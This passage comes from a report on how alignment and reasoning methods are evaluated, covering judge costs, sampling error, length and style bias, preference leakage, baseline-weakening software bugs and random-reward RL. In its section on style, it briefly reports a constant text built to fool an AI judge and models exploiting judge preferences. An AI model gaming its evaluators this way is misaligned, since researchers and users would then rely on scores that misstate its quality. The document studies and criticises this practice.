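| Twelve settings, then two more seeds for the best one | 112 | 5,800 | 3,920 | 840 |
| Twelve settings with three seeds each | 288 | 14,900 | 10,080 | 840 |

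Judging every run adds about two thirds to the training bill. Many academic groups may find judging harder to pay for than training, because they can train for free on a university cluster but have to pay cash for a judge. If Meng and colleagues had trained and judged all 976 combinations in their published grids, the judging would have cost about $34,000.

### Agent tests cost far more

Hugging Face reports a similar cost for one pass of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests AI agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The pass cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. That is $1.84 per attempt, about 150 times the price of one AlpacaEval verdict. Most of the money pays for running the agents. A single pass is also a poor measure of reliability. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent's success rate can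 fall from 60% on a single run to 25% if it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running all of HAL eight times would cost about $320,000.

The chat benchmarks in most alignment papers are very different from HAL, since the model answers once or twice and a judge reads the result. Tests of how a model behaves as an agent, such as whether it respects safety limits during a long coding job, are much closer to HAL. Judging can also get expensive when the output is long. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce research papers, grading one attempt costs $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge and about $830 with the stronger o1.

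Comparing alignment methods is also partly like the third kind of test in Hugging Face's survey, in which every evaluation requires training. The Well, a collection of physics simulations, needs 80 training runs to test one new architecture (five learning rates on each of 16 datasets), and nobody has a general way to shorten such tests. Static question sets are easier to shorten. Researchers have cut the compute for HELM, a large language model benchmark, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. This works because the models in such rankings differ a lot, but distinguishing two alignment methods a few points apart takes more prompts.

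### Where papers save

Judging only the final models is the cheapest plan and cuts the bill for 112 runs from $3,920 to $840, but the team then has to choose settings by the loss or another proxy for win rate. A team can also save money by training and judging each method only once, as Tsai and colleagues did throughout their study of Direct Nash Optimization.

Some teams leave out baselines at the judging stage. *Triple Preference Optimization* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) proposed TPO, a method that learns from three ranked answers per prompt instead of two. For Mistral models, the paper reports chat scores only for DPO and TPO, "due to the cost" of the chat benchmarks. It lists scores on automatically graded tests for six other preference methods in all five Mistral setups, so the team already had those 30 models. Running them through Arena-Hard would have cost about $750 at LMSYS's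 rate, and less with the cheaper judge the team used.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways of removing or relabeling bad pairs in preference data. They trained a model with DPO on each cleaned dataset and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a model trained on the original data. To limit the cost, they judged only 200 prompts per comparison. They showed GPT-4o each pair of answers in both orders, which cancels any preference for whichever answer comes first but doubles the fee. For the same money, they could have judged 400 prompts once each, with the answers in random order. That usually gives a smaller sampling error, unless the order affects the verdict more than the choice of prompts does.

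Another weakness is that their main measure, the win-tie rate, counts a tie as a success, so a cleaning method that changed nothing would score above 50% whenever the judge calls some ties. On the UltraFeedback data, all 13 methods scored between 58% and 69%, but a separate reward model rated only three of them higher on average than the uncleaned baseline. The reward model may be wrong, but 50% is clearly not the break-even point here.

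### Two papers that changed the judge

Using a cheaper judge muddles the literature more than any other saving. Saeidi and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's default GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o, mainly for reliability and secondarily for the lower price. To check the substitution, they had both judges score the same answers from a TPO model. Three volunteer researchers then reviewed 100 of the verdicts and agreed more often with GPT-4o. Most papers do less, but because all the answers came from TPO, the check can't show whether GPT-4o favors TPO over the baselines. Saeidi and colleagues also note that their Arena-Hard scores no longer match those in the SimPO paper, and they attribute the difference to the judge.

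Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, used GPT-4.1 for all three chat benchmarks "owing to cost considerations". Their method, MixDPO, trains on clear-cut pairs with DPO and on ambiguous ones with SFT. For the baselines they took models that Meng and colleagues had released, generated new answers and had GPT-4.1 judge them. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 can therefore be set beside the originals:

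| Llama-3-8B model | Meng and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo judging | Pang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 judging | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.2 | 3.7 | −2.5 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 9.4 | −8.8 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 6.8 | −15.2 |

SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points under the old judge but trails it by 2.6 under the new one. The judge may not be the only cause, because the answers were regenerated, possibly with different settings. Still, the scores changed by such different amounts that no single correction could convert one column into the other.

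Scores from different judges can't be compared in the same table, because a win rate measures how often one judge prefers a model to one opponent. Judges differ in strictness and in how much they favor length and formatting, so changing the judge helps some models and hurts others. Changing the opponent can do the same. In Tsai and colleagues' study, the second round of Direct Nash Optimization scored 4.6 points higher than offline DPO against GPT-4o, but 1.5 points lower against an older GPT-4.

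Comparing win rates from different judges can reverse a ranking. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, MixDPO's best score is 29.5 and SimPO's is 24.7. SimPO's score on the public leaderboard, which uses the default judge, is 44.7. A later paper that copied the leaderboard score would put MixDPO 15.2 points behind SimPO instead of 4.8 points ahead. Pang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring every model themselves. Their claim of consistent improvement is less solid, since on Arena-Hard with the Llama-3-8B model, MixDPO scored 16.6 and plain DPO scored 20.4.

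### Sampling error on 805 and 500 prompts

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of all the things people might ask, and another sample would give a slightly different win rate. If the judge's verdicts are simple wins and losses, the standard error of a win rate p on n prompts is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For two models scored separately, the variances add, so when both have about the same win rate the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. In percentage points:

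| Prompts | Standard error at a 20% win rate | Standard error at a 50% win rate | Difference needed, both models near 20% | Difference needed, both models near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| 500 (Arena-Hard) | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 805 (AlpacaEval 2) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

Arena-Hard's 1,000 verdicts come from judging 500 prompts twice each, so the sample size is 500. AlpacaEval's real errors are a little smaller than the formula gives, because its judge outputs probabilities rather than wins and losses. For length-controlled win rates, the software prints a standard error, at most 0.26 points in Tsai and colleagues' runs, but it reflects the fit of the regression and omits the variation from the choice of prompts. A proper estimate would resample the prompts and refit the regression each time.

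Several published leads are smaller than the difference needed:

| Comparison | Test | Scores | Lead | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO over DPO, Llama-3-8B (Meng and colleagues) | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 20.3 and 15.5 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| TPO over DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Saeidi and colleagues) | Arena-Hard | 42.4 and 40.9 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| TPO over DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct (Saeidi and colleagues) | Arena-Hard | 27.2 and 19.9 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
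| MixDPO over SimPO, Mistral-7B (Pang and colleagues) | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 6.7 and 5.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Direct Nash Optimization, third round over second (Tsai and colleagues) | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 48.3 and 44.7 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Best cleaning method over majority vote, UltraFeedback (Yeh and Li) | 200 prompts | 69.0 and 65.0 | 4.0 | 9.2 |

Both TPO scores are also the best of three or four versions of the method, so some of each lead may come from picking the highest-scoring version. A lead smaller than the error may still be real, but the test was too small to show it.

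Telling apart two models with win rates near 20% that differ by 2 points takes about 3,100 prompts. Judging that many would cost only $38 per model at AlpacaEval's rate, but AlpacaEval has just 805 prompts.

### Paired comparison

The thresholds in the last table are stricter than necessary because they treat the two models as if they had answered different prompts, when both answered the same ones. Some prompts are hard for any small model and others are easy, and comparing the models prompt by prompt cancels this shared difficulty. The paired method takes the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt, then computes the standard error of the average difference. If the two models' scores have a correlation of ρ and similar spread, the paired standard error equals the unpaired one multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

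When each verdict is a plain win or loss, only the prompts on which two models got different verdicts affect a paired comparison. In an invented example with 805 prompts, both models beat the reference answer on 77, only model A does on 100, and only model B does on 70. Their win rates are 22.0% and 18.3%, a lead of 3.7 points for model A. If the two sets of verdicts are treated as separate samples, the lead has a standard error of 2.0 points and is not significant. The paired calculation gives a standard error of √(100 + 70)/805, or 1.6 points, which makes the lead 2.3 standard errors and therefore significant.

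A paired analysis needs only the stored verdicts, with no extra judging. It could plausibly settle the comparison between the second and third rounds of Direct Nash Optimization, where a correlation of 0.45 would be enough. TPO's 1.5-point lead on Llama would require a correlation of about 0.94, which seems very unlikely for two models that write quite different answers. Tsai and colleagues state that they did not do a paired analysis, and readers can't do one from a table of averages.

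### Training runs vary too

All of this concerns two particular trained models, but a paper's claim is about two methods. Training again with another seed would produce a somewhat different model for each method. An error bar computed from prompts leaves out that variation, however many prompts there are.

Suppose the difference between two models has a prompt error of 2.0 points, and retraining moves each method's score with a standard deviation of 1.5. The full standard error is then

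$$\sqrt{2.0^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.9$$

and the lead needed for significance rises from 3.9 points to 5.7. An unlimited supply of prompts would still leave an error of 2.1 points. Only more training runs reduce it, and they are the expensive part.

Results in single-run papers offer some hints of how large the variation can be. Saeidi and colleagues trained TPO twice on Llama, splitting the same total batch size differently across the GPUs, which in principle should hardly matter. The Arena-Hard score of their best version fell from 42.4 to 40.8, just under DPO's 40.9. Tsai and colleagues have three runs of Direct Nash Optimization with the same starting model, annotator and rating margin, with length-controlled win rates of 45.3, 43.9 and 37.7. The lowest came from separate code with a cap on training steps, so chance alone doesn't explain the 7.6-point spread. But the reported lead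 over offline DPO was 8.3 points, and with the lowest run it would have been 0.7.

### Length, and how far the correction goes

A method can also raise its win rate by fitting the judge's biases. More prompts and seeds don't remove this advantage, since it is the same every time.

Long answers are the best-known case. The regression that Dubois and colleagues use to correct for them has the form

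$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the model's quality, Δ is how much longer its answer is than the reference, φ is how much the judge rewards this model for extra length, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so a very long answer gets little more credit than a long one.

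Estimating φ requires wins and losses from the same model with answers of different relative length. If nearly every answer is much longer than the reference, the tanh is close to 1 on almost every prompt, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the model's quality. Dubois and colleagues also added a mild penalty that keeps φ small, to stop anyone from gaming the correction by deliberately cutting off weak answers. When length and quality can't be separated, that penalty shifts some of the length effect into θ, so a uniformly long-winded model would keep part of the advantage it gets from length.

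*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem about one of its own models, whose answers had grown by an average of 1,883 characters, and notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check for it. The paper suggests asking such a model for shorter and longer answers, so that the regression data include some variation in length.

Even in ordinary cases the correction is partial. In Dubois and colleagues' test with brief and detailed answers, Mixtral's corrected score barely changed (23.0 to 23.7), but GPT-4-0613's ranged from 21.6 to 33.8. Some of that difference may be fair, because a very short answer can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a single Llama model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only its target length changed. That 6-point range is larger than SimPO's original lead over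 DPO on Llama-3-8B. The paper proposes writing the desired length into each test prompt, which removes the ambiguity about length but tests a slightly different skill.

Tsai and colleagues show how much adjusting for length can change a result. When they removed GPT-4o's answers from the training data, the length-controlled win rate fell by 6.9 points, but the raw win rate fell by only 0.9. The model trained on the full data wrote answers averaging 5,324 characters, twice as long as those of the model trained without GPT-4o's answers, and nobody has validated the correction for text of that length. When the raw and corrected figures disagree this much, it makes sense to compare answers of matched length before trusting either figure.

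### Style and constant answers

Judges also respond to formatting, such as lists. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for style or length because its creators had found that human raters had similar preferences, but models proved able to exploit the judge's preferences far more than those of humans. The same regression can include a term for any countable feature, such as the number of list items, but it corrects only for the features someone thought to include. When a list is the clearest way to answer, as it sometimes is, the correction also takes away points the model deserved.

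In the extreme case, a model can exploit the judge without any ability at all. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zheng and colleagues (not the team behind MT-Bench) in which a "model" returned the same text to every prompt. The text was designed to fool the judge, and it got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Correcting for length doesn't prevent this because the text doesn't rely on length to fool the judge.

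Ordinary DPO training on a fixed dataset is unlikely to produce such a text. The risk is greater when a model is trained on the judge's verdicts over several rounds, or when a team picks the best of many runs by benchmark score. A cheap check is to shuffle a model's answers so that each is paired with the wrong prompt, then judge them again. The score should collapse if it came from answering the prompts. This check catches constant or nearly constant answers, but not a model that answers the question and adds a flattering phrase. A second judge may catch that, unless the phrase raises the scores from both judges.

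### Judges related to the training data

Preference leakage is a judge's bias toward models that learned from the judge or a related model. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that measured this bias with an index. The index averaged about 24% when the same model generated the training data and judged the result, and about 3–9% when the generator and judge were two models from the same family. The index isn't measured in win-rate points, so readers can't subtract it directly from a published gain.

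Tsai and colleagues' own study is heavily exposed to leakage, since GPT-4o was teacher, opponent and judge. When Llama 3.1 70B did the rating instead, the trained model gained 8.4 points over the starting model, compared with 13.6 when GPT-4o did it. The 5.2-point difference could be due to leakage, or GPT-4o may be the better rater. The experiment can't separate these explanations because GPT-4o judged both versions.

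Using the judge or a related model to prepare training data doesn't always give the trained model a visible advantage. Pang and colleagues ran MixDPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with difficulty ratings from GPT-4o-mini and again with scores from an unrelated reward model. GPT-4.1, from the same company as GPT-4o-mini, scored the two versions 29.5 and 29.0. In Yeh and Li's study, GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the tools for cleaning data. When it was used to remove pairs it classified as mislabeled from a dataset of human preferences, the resulting model had a win-tie rate of 49%, one of the lowest in the comparison. In both cases, though, the GPT model only rated or filtered answers that others had written. Training a model to imitate the judge's own prose is probably a more direct way to get higher scores from that judge.

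Judge bias distorts a reported gain mainly when the baseline and the new method learned from different data. If both train on the same pairs, both pick up the traits in that data that the judge scores highly, and most of the bias cancels. It doesn't cancel in Tsai and colleagues' comparison with offline DPO, because only the new method learned from GPT-4o's answers.

The usual correction is to evaluate each model again with a judge from another developer. If only the final models are rescored, this costs about $35 per model at LMSYS's rates. The second judge will have its own preferences, and models from different companies may have been trained on each other's text. Still, if both judges prefer the new method by a similar margin, leakage is a much less likely explanation. If they disagree, human raters have to decide, and the human samples in these papers are too small for that. Saeidi and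 colleagues had people review 100 verdicts, and Yeh and Li had them review 50 pairs of answers.

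## Baselines weakened by software bugs and wrong evaluation settings

A second judge can expose bias in the first, but it can't reveal a bug in a baseline's training. The best-documented errors of this kind come from work on mathematical reasoning, where researchers train models to solve competition problems and automatically check each final answer against a key.

Alignment researchers use the same training software as reasoning researchers, and often the same open models, so the same bugs can damage their baselines. The resulting errors may differ in size, because an answer checker gives no credit to a solution that never states its result in the expected form, while an LLM judge might still rate it highly. Alignment papers also tend to start every method from one SFT model, so a poor SFT stage would hurt all the methods, whereas in the reasoning papers SFT was itself one of the methods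 being compared.

### Two bugs in shared training software

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) investigated a group of newer "mixed-policy" methods that were reported to beat the standard way of training reasoning models. The standard way is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions from a stronger model, followed by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward for correct ones. Mixed-policy methods blend the two stages. Five of them were used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, on the same 46,000 problems.

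A GPU often can't process a whole training batch at once, so software splits the batch into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the model once. To free space on the GPU, DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can copy the gradients to the computer's main memory and run the optimizer there. From September 2024, a bug made DeepSpeed copy only the first micro-batch's gradient. The GPU still computed and added up the others, but the optimizer never received them. With eight micro-batches per batch, seven eighths of the examples would have had no effect on the model.

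DeepSpeed has since adopted the fix, which moves one function call so that it runs after every micro-batch. The bug could affect any program that used this memory-saving option, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, three popular tools for SFT and preference optimization.

OpenRLHF also miscalculated the loss. SFT should give every answer token in a batch equal weight, but OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages. If one small batch has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each token in the first gets nine times the weight of each token in the second. The code came from pretraining, where every batch contains the same number of tokens and the two calculations give the same result.

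Limozin and colleagues repaired the bugs separately and together, training each version with three seeds. They also ran the same SFT in verl, a separately written framework that does not use DeepSpeed:

| SFT version | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 25.8 | 85.9 | 43.8 | 48.3 |
| Only the loss repaired | 28.7 | 85.5 | 44.0 | 49.1 |
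| Only the optimizer repaired | 35.1 | 88.6 | 49.4 | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 34.9 | 89.7 | 49.8 | 54.0 |
| verl | 33.6 | 90.0 | 50.2 | 53.8 |

AIME is a difficult American high school competition, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge. Repairing the optimizer alone recovers 5.1 of the 5.7 points. The repaired OpenRLHF closely matches verl, which is good evidence that both are now correct, since two separately written programs would be unlikely to lose the same amount to different errors.

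The optimizer bug hurt only the SFT baselines. The teams built their mixed-policy methods in verl, but at least two teams trained their SFT baselines in OpenRLHF or Llama-Factory. The loss bug was less one-sided because early versions of verl had it too.

### The corrected comparison

With SFT repaired, the standard two-stage pipeline beat every mixed-policy method on mathematics:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of six math tests | Llama-3.1-8B, average of five math tests |
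|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT then reinforcement learning, corrected | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| SRFT, published score | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT, published score | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT, published score | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT, re-run | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY, re-run | 46.3 | 14.4 |

The lead over the best competing method is 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. A version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500 still scored 55.6 on Qwen and used little more than half of LUFFY's training compute.

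Both leads are measured against published scores. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one seed each, because the runs were expensive. Their LUFFY run scored 3.8 points below the published average of 50.1, so it may itself be a weak baseline. The published score is the safer comparison, and the corrected pipeline beats it too.

The Llama comparison also involves a difference in prompts as well as training. Earlier researchers gave Llama a simpler prompt, reporting that it could not follow the full one, but Limozin and colleagues found that it could after proper SFT. The prompt is unlikely to explain the 22-point difference. Llama was trained on much less mathematics than Qwen and rarely solves a problem without SFT, so reinforcement learning has few correct answers to reward. After SFT, Llama started at about 60% of the maximum training reward, while LUFFY and ReLIFT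 never got above 30%.

On three tests of science and general knowledge, the pipeline averaged 59.9, below SRFT's published average of 62.5. Limozin and colleagues also point out that mixed-policy training might still help a model that has had proper SFT, a combination none of these papers tried. Their result removes the evidence for the published gains on mathematics but does not show that the methods are useless.

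### A low learning rate, and copied scores

The SFT baseline in the SRFT paper was weak because it was poorly tuned. Fu and colleagues, who invented SRFT, trained the baseline with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size that the LUFFY and ReLIFT teams used. When Limozin and colleagues repeated Fu and colleagues' setup, SFT averaged 48.3. With the other teams' settings it averaged 53.8, which reduced SRFT's margin from 7.6 points to 2.1. The SRFT paper itself reported 49.7 for SFT, a margin of 6.2, but even by that figure most of the gain over SFT came from the poor tuning. The settings lowered the baseline's score by 5.5 points, about as much as the two bugs lowered the OpenRLHF version's.

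The Prefix-RFT paper then took its weak SFT scores from the LUFFY paper, much as metric learning papers had copied the scores of badly implemented losses. Readers would have seen the same SFT scores in two papers, although only one team had measured them. The other two cases are less certain. The ReLIFT team used Llama-Factory but did not release its configuration, so outsiders cannot tell whether the faulty option was on. The HPT paper gives no details of its SFT setup beyond an intention to follow earlier work closely. Limozin and colleagues assume both have the same problem.

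### Starting models that scored too low

A baseline can also look weak because researchers measured it badly. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, several of which reported large gains from one training example or from rewards unrelated to correctness. They compared each paper's score for the untrained starting model with scores from Qwen's official releases or from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested many models under standard conditions. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for their starting models than these sources did. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was also below the untrained model's score from these sources.

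They suspected that several evaluation settings weakened the baselines. The program that extracts answers may miss correct ones, the output limit may cut solutions short, or the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, may not suit the model. Showing a model a few solved examples in the prompt can also help it answer in the right format. If training mainly fixes such problems, users could get much of the gain without training.

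Two of the seven papers show how much the starting score matters. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained models on a single problem, repeated many times. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, compared rewards for correct answers with rewards given at random. Their starting model scored about 49% on MATH-500. The "better start" column gives the score that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the same model:

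| Training, with MATH-500 accuracy in % | Published start | After training | Better start | Published gain | Gain over better start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 73.6 | 51.7 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| One example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 79.2 | 64.3 | 28.2 | 14.9 |
| One example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 71.0 | 78.0 | 84.9 | 7.0 | −6.9 |
| Correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 49 | about 78 | 64.3 | 29.1 | about 14 |
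| Random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 49 | about 70 | 64.3 | 21.4 | about 6 |

The last two rows change the interpretation as well as the numbers. Random rewards achieve almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards by the published figures, but less than half when gains are measured from the higher baseline.

These corrected gains are rough because each subtracts a score measured in one setup from a score measured in another. A better setup might have raised the trained model's score too. For example, the R1-Distill model writes long solutions, which Wang and colleagues cut off at 8,192 tokens, while Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768. Training probably did not make this model worse, and may just have made it finish sooner.

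Hochlehnert and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-7B by testing both the starting model and three versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions scored between 76.5 and 79.4, or 12 to 15 points above the starting model. These gains are close to the 14 and 15 points in the table, so the corrected figures for this model are probably about right. Training on correct answers helps about half as much as published.

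### What the criticized researchers found themselves

Wang and colleagues had partly tested the objection in their own appendix. Only 60% of the 1.5B model's MATH-500 answers contained a final result in the required box, and about 40% of its responses broke down into repetition. They therefore trained the model with a reward for any readable final answer, right or wrong, which raised its score from 36.0 to about 65. Rewarding correct answers to the same single problem raised it to 72.8, so roughly four fifths of the gain came from producing a readable answer. When a second language model graded the untrained model and accepted correct answers outside the box, the score was almost the same, 35.8, because responses without a boxed result usually reached no answer at all.

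Wang and colleagues also put their training problem, with a solution the model had written, into the prompt as an example. The 7B model rose from 51.0 to 75.4 without any training, compared with 79.2 after training. Qwen's four official examples raised it only to 59.2, so the choice of example matters a good deal. They conclude that much of their method's gain, but not all, comes from fixing the format. Their numbers support this, although the abstract features the rise from 36.0 to 73.6.

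*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a June 2025 follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that the random-reward results hold across several prompts. It also reports that meaningless Latin filler text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, with no training. The filler scored higher than every standard prompt the team tried, including the one used by Hochlehnert and colleagues. This is a fair objection to treating 64.3 as the model's true score, but it also strengthens the criticism, because a nonsensical prompt raised the score nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

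### Thirty questions and one seed

Even a well-chosen setup gives unstable scores if the test is small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on AIME and a 40-question test. Changing the temperature shifted average scores by up to 15 points, and running one model on different computer clusters shifted its AIME score by up to 8 points.

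They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is precise enough to test some published claims. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over this model on several benchmarks, but the three versions of Open-RS scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7. The best led by 2.6 points, less than one standard error of the difference. DeepScaleR scored 37.0, a lead of more than three standard errors.

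Repeated runs still use the same 30 questions, and a method may happen to suit them. Testing on the next year's competition partly checks for this. DeepScaleR kept an 8-point lead on AIME 2025, but several methods that had improved on the 2024 questions gained little on the new ones. These extra evaluations require no training, so a group that lacks the budget for more training seeds can usually still run them.

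### Random rewards as a control

Random rewards are a useful control for any new reward, but most papers leave them out. If a method raises a model's score by 20 points and random rewards raise it by 21, the method's gain is no evidence that its reward carries useful information.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to a quirk of the training algorithm. GRPO, a relative of PPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. With random rewards, these changes should roughly cancel out. But GRPO also stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set factor, often 1.2. A token with a probability of 5% hits that limit at 6%, while one at 85% can rise almost to certainty. This can strengthen the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code,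 which seems to help even though it can't run the code. Under random rewards, the share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90%.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler test with two equally good choices. GRPO drifted toward the choice the model initially preferred, but a plainer algorithm did not.

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards often failed to help the open models Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Their co-author Nathan Lambert writes in a 2025 Interconnects article, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, that he had long assumed much of the small-scale work in this area was partly about formatting. The article gives an early figure of 15.8 points for the gain from random rewards, while the paper reports 21.4, so the result has not been especially stable.

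Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, asked when random rewards help. They proposed that it depends on whether the model is already good at the task, which they measured by how often at least one of several attempts is correct. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are some of the results, as accuracy in percent:

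| Model and test | Start | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, Operation puzzles | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen, BBH (mixed reasoning) | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama, Operation puzzles | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama, Logic puzzles | 28.8 | 34.4 | 23.6 |

Correct rewards helped in every row. Random rewards helped on the tasks that Wu and colleagues had classified as familiar to the model (Qwen on mathematics, both models on Operation puzzles) and hurt performance on the others. This pattern has exceptions, such as Qwen's 8.7-point gain on a set of logic puzzles that it could barely solve.

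The Operation puzzles help test a rival explanation, that Qwen had memorized the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 21% of the time. Neither model could do this for any Operation puzzle, yet random rewards still helped both. The effect therefore doesn't require memorization, though memorization may well contribute to it on MATH-500.

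Wu and colleagues also report a low baseline, scoring Qwen2.5-7B at 40.8 on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6. With 64.6 as the baseline, training on correct rewards gains about 6 points instead of 30, and training on random rewards lowers the score to 57.5. The comparison between correct and random rewards is more reliable, because Wu and colleagues tested both trained models in the same way.

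Researchers have not settled why random rewards work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, lists the algorithm's bias, memorized test questions and the model's general strength as competing explanations. It notes that the underlying studies used different prompts, models and algorithm settings. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), from the same month, describes training models with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of real questions. For Qwen, Llama and OLMo, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the string. This fits the idea that random rewards strengthen behavior that the prompt already brings out, and suggests that the effect is not limited to Qwen.

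### Why these errors survive

Researchers quickly find a bug that ruins their new method, because they know what score they hoped for and look for the cause when they don't get it. They have less reason to investigate a low baseline score, because it makes their method look successful. The DeepSpeed bug lasted about a year and a half. It caused no crash or warning, and training still produced a working model with plausible scores. A bug can also persist after it becomes public. Developers had described the loss-averaging error in blog posts in October 2024, but OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it when Limozin and colleagues wrote their paper in 2026.

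*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar error that its researchers caught in time. A default setting had switched off the model's written reasoning, so four GPUs ran for four hours generating answers without it, saved under a file name that indicated reasoning was on. The researchers noticed only because they had also re-run a known baseline that day, and its rate came out at 1.1% instead of the earlier 24%. Scoring the old answers again gave 24.1%, which ruled out the scoring program and pointed to how the new answers had been generated.

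That check works when an earlier correct result exists. If the baseline was wrong from the beginning, re-running it in the same software will reproduce the error. Only an independent implementation is likely to reveal it, as verl did for OpenRLHF.

The cost of labor is probably a bigger obstacle to that than the cost of compute, since someone has to make a second framework match the first in data, prompt format and settings, and then work out which one is wrong if the scores differ. Limozin and colleagues estimate that their shortened pipeline takes 3.63 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 80 hours for this, at a cost of roughly 150 dollars at the rental price used earlier. Repeating only the SFT stage would cost less.

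## Preference optimization methods compared again on equal terms

Fixing two bugs reversed a published ranking in mathematical reasoning. Several groups have checked whether the rankings of preference optimization methods are more reliable. They train many methods with the same code and starting model, and most groups also tune each method's settings.

### PPO after careful tuning

By early 2024, the best results in academic papers often came from DPO, while successful products such as ChatGPT and Claude relied on reinforcement learning against a reward model. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) investigated why PPO did poorly in the papers. They started with an ordinary PPO setup and a batch size of 64, then added three techniques one at a time. Advantage normalization puts the training signals from different answers on a common scale. Larger batches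 average over more answers before each update. The third technique slowly updates the reference model, which is normally frozen, to follow the model being trained, so that the penalty for drifting from the reference does not hold the trained model back too much.

They scored dialogue with a reward model that played no part in training, and programming by running the code against test cases. The dialogue model was Llama 2 7B and the programming model was Code Llama 34B:

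| Version | Dialogue, average reward | APPS, introductory problems solved (%) | APPS, competition problems solved (%) | CodeContests, solved within 1,000 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
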